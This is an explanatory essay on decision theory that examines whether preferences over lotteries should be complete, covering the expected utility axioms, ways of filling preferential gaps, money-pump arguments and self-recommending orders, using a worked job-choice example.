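# Totalizing Utility Functions and Whether Preferences over Lotteries Should Be Complete

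## What a complete preference order over lotteries is

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with what it believes and wants. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything that can deliberate and act. In expected utility theory, the orthodox account, the agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and prefers the option with the highest sum. This only works if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good.

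Most people's preferences are not complete. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Learning that one small pyramid would survive probably wouldn't settle it for her. An agent that is otherwise content with its preferences could fill such gaps by adopting a totalizing utility function. This is not a standard phrase, and here it means a utility function that ranks every pair of lotteries, including pairs on which the agent had no settled preference. The agent could also leave some of the gaps alone. The matter is far from settled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts incommensurable goods among the four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value,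 imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

### Lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. A sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. For any two lotteries X and Y, the mixture pX + (1−p)Y gives the agent X with probability p and Y otherwise. This mixture is also a lottery over outcomes, in which each outcome's probability is p times its probability in X plus (1−p) times its probability in Y.

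An agent weakly prefers X to Y (X ≽ Y) when it considers X at least as good as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and it is indifferent between them (X ~ Y) when both hold. When neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. A preference order is complete, or total, when it has no gaps.

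Whether anyone's preferences could have a gap depends on what a preference is. Revealed preference theory, popular among economists, identifies preference with choice or the disposition to choose. On that view preferences are automatically complete, because an agent that has to take one of two options always takes one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgment that one option is more desirable than another, which explains the choice and is distinct from it. On this view an agent can choose without having a preference. A donor who must pay either for two more people to become literate or for two more people to reach the age of sixty will pay for one, but may have no view about which is better. The dispute about gaps arises only if preferences are judgments of this kind.

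### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for expected utility to describe them. In modern form, these conditions are four axioms that apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

1. Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both).
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between Y and the mixture pX + (1−p)Z.
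4. Independence: for any p above 0 and below 1, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.

Completeness is the axiom at issue. The other axioms matter mainly because an agent that fills the gaps in its preferences will presumably want to keep satisfying those axioms. Continuity means that however bad an outcome is, the agent would accept some small enough risk of it for a modest gain. Many people deny this about their own deaths, yet they will cross the street, at some risk of being killed, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence means that which of two lotteries is better should not depend on what they have in common.

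The theorem concerns lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, meaning that the only changes to u that always preserve this representation are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

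Utilities can be derived from choices between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, then adjust p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4, which carries the same information. The method works only if she is indifferent at some value of p.

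The theorem implies that an observer could describe an agent's preferences as if the agent calculated utilities, not that the agent does so or has any such quantity in its head. It takes the probabilities as given, and it gives no meaning to the absolute utility of an outcome or to the claim that one person gains more from Bangkok than another. It also doesn't apply to agents that violate completeness, so one has to argue separately that violating completeness is a defect. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem, including this one, states that an agent which cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer is thereby liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some other available strategy beats.

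The authority of von Neumann and Morgenstern lends little support to the completeness axiom, because they had doubts about it. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes them as finding it "very dubious" whether the idealization behind the axiom is appropriate or even convenient. Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962, thought all the axioms implausible as descriptions of people but singled this one out as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

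### Gaps and indifference in an example

Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs and cares about two things, her career and her time at home. The function u1 scores each job for her career, and u2 scores it for her time at home. Job A scores 6 on u1 and 3 on u2, written (6, 3), and job B scores (3, 6). Each job also comes in a version with a little more pay and slightly shorter hours. These versions, A+ and B+, score (7, 4) and (4, 7). She considers one option at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both functions.

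On this rule A+ beats A, since 7 exceeds 6 and 4 exceeds 3, and B+ beats B in the same way. There is a gap between A and B, because u1 favours A and u2 favours B. This gap is different from indifference. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B, because she strictly prefers A+ to A. But A+ scores 7 against B's 3 on career and 4 against B's 6 at home, so there is still a gap between A+ and B.

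Indifference cannot behave like this. If she were indifferent between A and B, then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B would give A+ ≽ B by transitivity. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts her strict preference for A+ over A. So A+ ≻ B. When she is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them, even a single extra dollar, makes her prefer it. The essay *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (2013) makes the same argument in reverse. Suppose an agent prefers whichever of two schemes feeds more students, and cannot compare either scheme with a third scenario. If both failures of comparison are treated as indifference, transitivity forces the agent to be indifferent between the two schemes, which contradicts its preference for feeding more students.

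The gap also means that the measurement that worked for the traveller fails here. Add a dream job worth (10, 10) and an awful one worth (0, 0), and look for the chance p of the dream job (with the awful one otherwise) that is exactly as good as A. That lottery scores (10p, 10p). It beats A when p is 0.6 or more, and A beats it when p is 0.3 or less. Everywhere in between there is a gap, so no value of p makes her indifferent. A complete agent would have one number for A, but she has a range from 0.3 to 0.6. She therefore violates the continuity axiom as stated above, as well as completeness, because that axiom requires indifference at some p. This is why writers who drop completeness also change the continuity axiom. McCarthy and colleagues use a version that doesn't mention indifference: if every mixture of X and Y with some X in it is strictly better than Z, then Y is at least as good as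 Z. Her preferences satisfy this version, as well as transitivity and independence.

### Sets of utility functions and completions

The pair u1 and u2 is an example of what McCarthy and colleagues call a multi-representation, a set of utility functions that represents an agent's preferences in the sense that X ≽ Y holds exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. There are theorems on when an incomplete order has one. If the set contains a single function, there are no gaps and this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains more than one, a gap between two lotteries means that one function gives the first a higher expected utility and another gives the second a higher one. The functions are only a way to represent an incomplete order, and different sets can represent the same order. For example, adding the average of u1 and u2 to the job seeker's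 set would change none of her preferences, because whenever both functions give X at least as high an expected utility as Y, so does their average.

A completion of an incomplete order is a complete order that keeps every strict preference and ranks the pairs that the original order left unranked. The easiest way to produce one here is to take the weighted sum w·u1 + (1−w)·u2. A is then worth 6w + 3(1−w) = 3 + 3w, and B is worth 3w + 6(1−w) = 6 − 3w. The improved versions are each worth one more. Every lottery now has a single number, so every pair has a ranking, and the resulting order depends on w.

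| Weight w on u1 | Ranking of the four jobs, best first |
|---|---|
| below 1/3 | B+, B, A+, A |
| between 1/3 and 1/2 | B+, A+, B, A |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | A+, B+, A, B |
| above 2/3 | A+, A, B+, B |

Ties occur at the boundaries. When w is exactly 1/2, for example, A and B are both worth 4.5. The rankings disagree about nearly everything except that A+ is above A and B+ is above B, the only two judgments she started with about these four jobs.

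Over lotteries there are infinitely many ways to fill the gaps, one for every w, though the table makes it look as if there are only a handful. A lottery that gives A+ with probability q and A otherwise is worth 3+3w+q, which equals the value of B when w is 1/2 − q/6. As q goes from 0 to 1, this value of w falls from 1/2 to 1/3. So for any two weights in that range, some lottery of this kind beats B under one and loses to it under the other. Similar lotteries separate every other pair of weights. No two weights therefore yield the same total order, and her original preferences give no reason to choose one weight over another.

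The weight must lie strictly between 0 and 1. A 2/3 chance of A+ with a 1/3 chance of B+ scores (6, 5), which is strictly better than A at (6, 3). If all the weight is on u1, the two tie and the strict preference is lost. Ranking on u1 first and using u2 only to break ties would restore it. The result is a valid completion, but it violates continuity, and no utility function represents it. So a completion need not have a totalizing utility function, although weights strictly between 0 and 1 produce both.

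A weaker result holds for options without probabilities. If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are missing a comparison, no numbering can represent them exactly, because that requires completeness and transitivity. But John Wentworth points out in *Why Subagents?* that, as long as the preferences contain no cycle, the options can still be numbered so that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred one has the higher number. He calls this a "weak" utility function. Every option then has a number, but where a comparison is missing, as between pepperoni and mushroom pizza, the difference between the numbers may not mean anything.

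Many people think rationality demands more than the existence of a completion, though many others think it demands about that much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that an agent may have gaps if they could be filled without violating transitivity or any other rational requirement. The job seeker passes that test, since she has more than one completion. Requiring her to choose one and follow it is a further demand.

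### How an order can be imperfect

An order is imperfect if it has gaps or contains rankings the agent would revise on reflection. The case for a totalizing function depends greatly on which of these faults the order has, so it is a mistake to discuss them together, as people tend to do.

Sometimes there is an answer to which option the agent prefers, but the agent hasn't worked it out. It would find the answer with enough time, information or introspection. The comparison between the feeding schemes and the third scenario in *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* is a gap of this sort. The agent has a utility function and wants to maximize its expected value, but it doesn't know the probabilities and lacks the resources to find them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such incompleteness uniquely resolvable. Filling the gap means discovering what the agent prefers,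 so a totalizing function could get it right or wrong.

In other cases the agent's values don't determine a ranking, so more thought won't reveal one. The Encyclopedia divides these cases in two. Incompleteness may be multiply resolvable, meaning the agent could extend its preferences in several ways and nothing yet determines which. Or it may be irresolvable, typically because the options have different advantages that the agent can't compare, as when someone must say whether the death of a friend is worse than the deaths of two acquaintances. If the job seeker's gap is like this, she would be making up a weight of 0.6 rather than estimating it.

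People can't easily tell by introspection whether they have a preference they haven't yet found or have none to find. Either way, they will report that they can't decide, and a small improvement to one option won't change that. I think this is one reason the dispute has lasted.

The remaining fault is that an agent's ranking may be mistaken, even if it has no gaps. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* quotes Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will spend a lot of time in taxis. At least one of these preferences has to change, but coherence alone does not determine which one is wrong, since any of the six strict orders of the three cities would end the taxi rides.

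The economist Maurice Allais devised a subtler case. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now prefer the chance of $2,500. In each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect which option a person prefers, and the two preferences conflict. Some people revise one of their preferences when they see this, while others conclude that they should give up independence.

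Completing a preference order doesn't correct mistakes in it, because a completion keeps every strict preference, including the bad ones. A cycle like the one between the three cities has no completion, and no expected utility function can preserve both of the Allais preferences. An agent that moves to a totalizing function may therefore have to overturn some of its existing judgments as well as add new ones, and it needs a reason for each change.

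### Orders that recommend themselves

Adopting a preference order has consequences, so an agent can use its current order to judge which order it would prefer to have. An order is self-recommending if an agent that judges by it would not pick a different one.

On the stronger reading of that definition, an agent judging by its current order ranks that order at least as high as every rival, while on the weaker reading it ranks no rival higher. The two are equivalent for a complete order, because if no rival is higher then every rival is level or lower. An order with gaps can satisfy the weaker reading without satisfying the stronger. Suppose the job seeker expects a single choice, between A and B, and knows that she will take B if she keeps her present order and A if she adopts a weight of 0.9 on u1. Since she doesn't rank A against B, she doesn't rank the two orders against each other either,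 so her present order satisfies only the weaker reading.

The stronger reading has a precedent in the theory of induction. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis called a method for learning from evidence immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, he required the method's estimate of its own accuracy to be strictly higher than its estimate of any rival's. He described immodesty as a condition of stable trust, since someone who trusted a modest method should begin by following its recommendation to switch to another. The weaker reading is closer to Pettigrew's *On choosing how to choose* (2023), which requires only that a decision theory be among the options it permits.

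Passing either test proves little by itself. Pettigrew notes that a theory on which every option is permissible passes his test, and Lewis found that the only immodest method in the family he studied was sometimes one nobody could reasonably adopt. An order can also be self-recommending but imperfect, because the test uses the agent's current preferences, and reflection may bring in considerations that those preferences leave out. The hard case is an agent whose order passes at least the weaker test but still has gaps or errors.

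### Four answers

Some hold that rationality requires a complete order, so an agent with gaps in its preferences should fill them whether or not it would choose to. Others think the agent would fill them unprompted. Wentworth reversed his earlier view in *Why Not Subagents?* and argued that a system with incomplete preferences can precommit to more complete ones, or modify itself to have them, and do strictly better even by its original preferences. A third view is that some gaps should stay, because nothing in the agent's values would make one way of filling them correct. The least demanding view is that the agent should fill a gap only when a choice requires it. For example, a person who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four.

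## The view that rationality requires a complete order

The best-known argument that gaps in an agent's preferences are irrational is that they can lead it to pay money for something it could have kept for free. An agent that maximizes expected utility and thinks ahead never does this, so the gaps look like a fault in the agent rather than a mere absence of opinion.

Philosophers call this a money-pump argument. Donald Davidson, J.C.C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955. In it, a job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. If the dean charges him $20 for every swap, then after three swaps he has the contract he started with and $60 less. He pays each time because he prefers the new contract to the one he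 gives up. A gap in his preferences would not give him this motive, so an argument against gaps needs further premises.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) works out such an argument for completeness in detail, and he returned to the subject in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* (2025). The book requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance and that the exploiter not rely on any knowledge the agent lacks, because losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. Under these conditions the dean's scheme fails as it stands, since a candidate who knows all three offers can work backwards from the last one and see that he should stop after the first swap. Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that a candidate who thinks ahead still pays, and he aims to exploit people with gaps in their preferences in the same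 way.

### The basic pump

The job seeker from the earlier example scores jobs on career and time at home. She doesn't rank A+ (7, 4) against B (3, 6), or B against A (6, 3), but she prefers A+ to A. Suppose she has been promised A+. A recruiter lets her swap it for B, and if she does, he will let her swap B for A. She knows about both offers from the start. Neither swap goes against any of her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with a job that is worse on both career and time at home than the one she could have had by refusing.

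This can't happen to someone whose preferences are complete and transitive. If she were indifferent between A+ and B, she would prefer B to A, because A is worse than A+, so she would refuse the last swap. No weighting of her two scores leads to both swaps either. If the weight on her career is below 1/3, she takes B and keeps it, and if it is above 1/3, she never gives up A+.

Gustafsson builds this difference into his definition of a gap. Otherwise, someone with complete preferences could relabel every case of indifference as a gap without becoming any easier to exploit, and the completeness axiom would have no practical content. So he stipulates that a gap remains after at least some small worsening of one of the options, which he calls a souring. He also assumes that if the gap remains after a souring of one option, it remains after some souring of the other. This assumption could fail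 for someone who can't compare existing with never existing, since there may be no slightly worse way of never existing. Gustafsson sets such cases aside because nobody could face those outcomes in a choice. The assumption holds for the job seeker, whose gap between A+ and B+ remains whichever job gets slightly worse.

The basic pump is weak because rationality permits her to take the loss but doesn't require it. She could keep A+, or she could swap it for B and decline the last swap, and neither outcome is worse than anything else she could have had. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing when rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. He concedes that this one isn't forcing and that it would be a poor business for the recruiter, who may only exchange one job for another. An agent with gaps in its preferences may lose something here, but nobody has shown that it will, or that it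 did anything wrong if it doesn't.

### From a permitted loss to an irrational choice

In his reply, Gustafsson first considers what would follow if she made both swaps. He relies on four principles, paraphrased here in plainer words.

1. The Irrationality of Single Sourings: an agent that knows what is on offer, gives up an option, and then chooses a souring of it, has made an irrational sequence of choices.
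2. Rational Decomposition: if a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices in the sequence is irrational.
3. Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
4. Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

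Suppose that her preferences are rational and that she swaps A+ for B and then B for A. The sequence is irrational by principle 1, so by principle 2 at least one of the swaps was irrational. By the time she swapped B for A, A+ was out of reach, and she doesn't rank A and B against each other, so by principle 3 that swap was not irrational. Giving up A+ was therefore irrational. By principle 4, it would have been just as irrational if she had then kept B.

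Gustafsson calls the resulting rule of caution Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Under this rule, she must not take a step that could leave her choosing between a souring of what she has now and something she doesn't prefer to that souring. He also gives a more general version, though he admits the argument for it is slightly less conclusive. Under that version, she should avoid an option if it might lead, through choices that aren't irrational, to something worse than the alternative, and could not lead to anything better.

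Rational Decomposition is the principle that turns a permitted loss into a charge against a particular choice. Without it, one could say that making both swaps is irrational though neither swap is. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has defended a view like this. Treat the job seeker as undecided between several complete orders, some of which put B above A+ while others put A above B. Each swap is then an improvement according to one of these orders, but no order recommends both. So Rabinowicz condemns the pair of swaps and neither of its members. (He models gaps with a set of orders here. Whether someone who is undecided in this way has gaps, or has preferences that are indeterminate, is a separate question that Gustafsson takes up in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*.)

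Gustafsson answers that, as stated, the example has her consider each swap as if it were the only one. Rabinowicz can repair this by supposing that she gives up A+ in the mistaken belief that she will keep B. The more basic reply is that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. If she did nothing irrational at any moment, then at no moment did the rule against the sequence forbid her choice. If the rule instead makes it irrational to complete the sequence, then swapping B for A is irrational, and the example doesn't refute Rational Decomposition. We would then have to reject Separability, since the swap is irrational only because of a job she can no longer have.

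### A pump that forces the loss

If the recruiter follows the rule of caution, she keeps A+ and the basic pump fails. Caution doesn't help in a variant from the economist Peter Hammond, where every option at the start leads to a later choice in which she may take a worse version of something she could have had. But that variant also permits a loss without requiring one. Gustafsson's own scheme, the Precaution Money Pump, exploits her caution.

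Let A− be a version of A with lower pay and longer hours, scoring (5, 2). She starts with A+ and knows she will get up to four offers. If she accepts one, the offers stop.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (6, 3) | offer 2 |
| 2 | A− (5, 2) | offer 3 |
| 3 | B+ (4, 7) | offer 4 |
| 4 | B (3, 6) | she keeps A+ (7, 4) |

She works backwards from offer 4, where she would choose between B and A+. She doesn't rank these, so she might choose either. At offer 3 she can have B+ for certain. Declining might leave her with B, which is worse, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B+, since she doesn't rank A+ against it. By the rule of caution, she would accept. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between A− and B+. She doesn't rank those either, so she might accept A−. At offer 1 she can have A for certain, while declining might leave her with A− and couldn't get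 her anything she prefers to A. By the same rule, she accepts A, although she could have had A+ by declining every offer.

This is a forcing pump. She faces only one offer, and the rule requires her to accept it.

A familiar objection to this backward reasoning is that it predicts what she would do at offer 4, which she could reach only by declining an offer she ought to have accepted. Someone who has just acted irrationally may have no reason to trust herself to be rational next time. In reply, Gustafsson assumes only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, at offers she can reach without an irrational choice. He then eliminates the possibilities one at a time.

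Suppose she could reach all four offers without an irrational choice. She might then take B at offer 4, so the rule of caution makes it irrational to decline offer 3. This is a contradiction, so she can't rationally reach offer 4. Suppose instead that she could rationally reach offer 3. She would accept B+ there, so she might take A− at offer 2, and caution makes it irrational to decline offer 1, which is again a contradiction. Finally, suppose she can rationally reach offer 2 but no further. She would then have to accept A− at offer 2, so offer 1 is a choice between A and A−, and she prefers A. Declining offer 1 is therefore irrational.

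The loss can also grow. If her gaps are wide enough that small differences in money don't close them, an exploiter can put many of these pumps in a row, each with a slightly smaller payment than the one before. The exploiter can then begin by asking for a large sum to go away, and she ought to pay it.

Gustafsson uses what he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability to draw a conclusion about her preferences from the loss. She made no mistake in carrying out her preferences and still paid for something she could have had for free, so the fault must lie in the preferences.

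### Declining the last swap

Keeping A+ through all four offers violates none of the job seeker's preferences. She would have to choose A+ over B at offer 4, which is allowed. Under the rule of caution, she gives up some of her pay at offer 1 only because she might otherwise accept A− at offer 2, but nothing forces her to accept it. If she can count on herself to turn A− down, she seems to have no reason to give up the pay. Critics find the rule unintuitive for this reason, although it kept her out of the basic pump.

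Gustafsson considers an objection involving an agent who always settles ties by the same rule, and so is certain that she would later turn down A−. He replies that the four principles behind the rule of caution don't refer to her beliefs, so they should be equally plausible whether or not she is certain. If the objection seems to work, he suspects this is because people assume that it would be irrational for her to break her tie-breaking rule. This assumption contradicts Separability, since the jobs she can reach from offer 2 onwards are the same whether or not she made a rule earlier.

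The dispute is over whether an agent's past may bear on what she should do next. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley considers one of the crucial assumptions behind money-pump arguments likely false. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory, when they could look at the full decision tree and choose a path through it. That is a little unfair to Gustafsson, whose agents do look ahead and can remember anything. Separability implies only that an option they have already lost gives them no reason to choose one way or another.

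Gustafsson defends this by comparing the alternative to the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose she has given up A+ for B and the recruiter now offers her A. A+ is gone whatever she does, so Gustafsson says she should be guided by her preference between the jobs she can still have, rather than refuse A because taking it would turn her earlier swap into a blunder. He adds that if she ends up with A, she will regret giving up A+ for B, not swapping B for A, since she didn't prefer B to A.

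The comparison with the sunk-cost fallacy is weaker for gaps than for other preferences. People who commit the fallacy usually pass up something they now prefer, like the man who sits through a bad film because he paid for the ticket. The job seeker passes up nothing she prefers when she keeps B. Her preferences don't settle the choice between A and B, so she has to decide some other way. Deciding by what she has already turned down is no worse by her own lights, and it guarantees that she won't end up with a souring of a job she could have had. The dean's candidate, by contrast, can decline the last swap only by keeping a contract he likes less than the one on offer, so letting his past choices decide means acting against a present preference.

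A critic who wants to allow gaps in an agent's preferences therefore has to deny Separability or Rational Decomposition. Denying that the sequence is irrational is less attractive, since it means that someone can knowingly give up a better job without being irrational. Separability seems weaker than Rational Decomposition, at least for choices between options that an agent doesn't rank. A critic can reject it for those choices alone, which leaves the case against the candidate's cycle intact. Rejecting it doesn't yet show that some workable choice rule keeps an agent with gaps from choosing irrational sequences in every decision tree. It also doesn't answer arguments that involve no series of choices, such as the one from lotteries over people's lives in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024).

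In Gustafsson's book, the argument for completeness doesn't use the other axioms, but the argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes both, and the argument for continuity assumes all the others. If he is wrong about completeness, he needs new arguments for the other axioms.

Someone could have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A person would therefore need only a method that ranks any pair when the need arises, much as a pocket calculator can add any two numbers it will take without storing a list of sums. This answers the common complaint that there are far too many options for anyone to form a preference between every two. It is less help with A and B, which the job seeker has compared at length,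 because the method would need a weight between career and home, and her values don't supply one.

### The argument from having to choose

A shorter argument for completeness starts from the revealed-preference view, on which an agent's choices are its preferences. The job seeker has to choose one option from every pair, so her choices form a complete order, and any talk of gaps describes only how she felt at the time. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), people have often defended the axiom by saying that "people, in the end, make choices".

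She will choose, but her choices need not form an order that any utility function could represent, because such an order must also be transitive. Suppose she takes B over A+, A over B+, A+ over A, and B+ over B, where A+ and B+ are small improvements on A and B. None of these choices goes against her preferences, because she prefers each improved option to the original and has a gap between the options in the other two pairs. Read as preferences, though, the choices form a cycle like that of the dean's candidate, with B above A+, A+ above A, A above B+, and B+ above B.

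Perhaps she would choose differently on different days. An observer who sees her sometimes take A and sometimes B can't explain this by indifference, because her choices between A+ and B vary just as much, but she always takes A+ over A.

If she happened to choose consistently, as if she gave her career a weight of 0.6, her choices would form a complete and transitive order. But having to choose doesn't make her consistent. Anyone who thinks she ought to be consistent needs a further reason, usually that inconsistent choosers lose money. The short argument therefore can't replace the money pump, since it needs that argument or something like it to get from choices to an order.

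Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, saw the difficulty of telling indifference from incompleteness. *Constructive Decision Theory* describes how he got around it by working with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation must be complete, because an agent can't prefer A to B and also prefer B to A. But expected utility theory also requires transitivity, which the relation lacks when the agent's preferences have a gap. Suppose she prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Then A+ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A, so transitivity would imply that A+ is not preferred to A, which contradicts her preference for A+.

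In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) treat the small-improvement argument for gaps as one of three possible arguments from insensitivity to small changes, and derive the exact conditions of rationality under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that these arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and that arguably they do so only if the underlying relation is complete. The job seeker's case fits this conclusion, because her choices between A+, A and B need no defence if she has a gap. If she has no gap, as the short argument has it, the same choices are evidence of intransitive preferences, which are much harder to defend.

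Actual choices are a poor basis for an order. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that if we define preference by choice, completeness amounts to the claim that people's choices don't change over time or when something irrelevant changes. Experimental psychologists have found that choices do change, even over very short periods. Choices also shift systematically with how the options are presented, so a defender of completeness can't explain all these changes as random deviations from a complete order. If the job seeker leans towards A when the recruiter talks about promotion and towards B when he talks about weekends, her choices reveal at least two orders, and the choices alone don't make any one of them hers.

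Economists who work only with choices can't take completeness for granted either. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment in which each subject divided money three ways under 50 different budgets, with new prices each time. It applies two standard tests of consistency: the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids two choices that directly contradict each other, and the generalized axiom, which forbids cycles of any length. Because the money is divided three ways, a subject can pass the weak test and fail the general one. The paper counts failing the weak test as a violation of completeness. Someone who passes it but fails the general test could have a complete preference, but not one that is also transitive. So if we require one stable order behind all fifty choices, the choices can refute completeness.

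Researchers have a practical reason to assume that preferences are complete. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* shows that without completeness, testing whether someone's choices maximize a preference becomes computationally hard and may require infinite data. This gives economists a reason to model the job seeker's preferences as if they had no gaps, but it doesn't give her a reason to get rid of those gaps.

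Someone who rejects this argument should deny its premise that a preference is nothing more than a choice. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) credits the economist Michael Mandler with making clear how much the case for completeness depends on this premise. *Constructive Decision Theory* says it would be strange for a theory that claims to describe people's tastes to leave no room for indecision, though a theory of consistent choice might leave none. If preferences were complete by definition, nobody could violate the axiom, so it couldn't be a requirement of rationality that the job seeker would have to change anything to meet.

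## The view that an incomplete order would choose to complete itself

The job seeker can answer the money pump by rejecting one of its principles, because those principles come from outside her preferences. Another argument for completeness relies only on what she already prefers. If she expects to do better by both of her own scores with a complete order than with her present one, she has a reason to switch that she can't reject as coming from outside her preferences.

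### Choosing a way of choosing

Pettigrew objects that a money pump shows only that a decision theory does badly in one series of choices, and the theory might make up for this in other situations. Weighing the bad cases against the good ones requires a decision theory, and to avoid begging the question, Pettigrew uses the one being tested. He supposes that an agent must choose among rival theories before it knows which decision it will face, and asks whether the agent's own theory permits it to choose that same theory.

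If the answer is no, he argues, the theory can't be correct. A correct theory permits exactly those options that are rationally permissible. If it also forbids its own use, then it is irrational to use a theory that gives the right verdict every time, which is absurd. (He sets aside theories that are too complicated for the agent to apply.)

Expected utility theory passes this test without permitting every option, which would make passing trivial. This holds at least in Savage's version, where an agent's choice doesn't affect which state the world is in. In every decision the agent might face, the theory selects an option with the highest expected utility by the agent's own probabilities. No rival theory does better in any of those decisions, so none does better on average.

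An order with gaps doesn't settle every choice, so the job seeker's case needs an extra step. Suppose that when she doesn't rank two jobs, she takes whichever comes first on the list. She then usually fails the stronger version of the test, because some completion would give her the other job, which she doesn't rank against the one she took. But this failure gives her no reason to change, because it doesn't identify a rival she prefers.

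She passes the weaker version when she expects only the choice between A and B, but she can fail it when she expects a wider range of choices. Pettigrew's own calculations show how, though they concern agents with incomplete probabilities rather than incomplete preferences. Such an agent has a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The same mathematics applies to both cases, because an option that pays a in one state and b in another has expected utility ra + (1−r)b if the first state has probability r, just as a job that scores (a, b) is worth wa + (1−w)b if career has weight w. The job seeker corresponds to an agent who has no idea how likely the first state is.

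Pettigrew considers choices between two options whose payoffs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He tests two popular rules for agents with a set of functions. Maximality forbids an option only if one particular alternative beats it on every function. E-Admissibility forbids an option if every function favours some alternative to it, even if different functions favour different alternatives. The two rules agree when there are only two options. Both fail for all the ranges of probability he plots, because every function in the set gives a higher expected utility to a rule that uses only the range's midpoint.

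Half the time, one of the job seeker's two jobs beats the other on both scores, and she takes it. Its career score is then the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. The other half of the time there is a gap, and she takes the first job on the list, whose career score averages 1/2. So she averages 7/12, or about 0.583, for career, and the same for time at home. If she instead took the job with the larger total score, she would average 37/60, or about 0.617, on each. She prefers this, so her present way of choosing fails even the weaker test.

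Any weight on career between about 0.38 and 0.62, not just equal weights, beats her list on both scores. A weight outside that range does better on one score and worse on the other. She would rather use any weight in the range than carry on as she is, but she doesn't rank those weights against each other, because a higher one always brings more career and less time at home.

The result also depends on her choosing arbitrarily when her preferences don't rank the two jobs. Her preferences allow her to take either one, so she could always take the job with the larger total. She would then average 0.617 on each score without changing her preferences. The calculation therefore counts against an incomplete order only when the agent chooses arbitrarily between unranked options.

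Whether a decision theory undermines itself also depends on the choices an agent expects to face. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek claim that theories that accommodate attitudes to risk undermine themselves when the agent is uncertain in some ways about its future decisions. An agent that expects few choices may have nothing to correct in its preferences.

### From a committee to a contract

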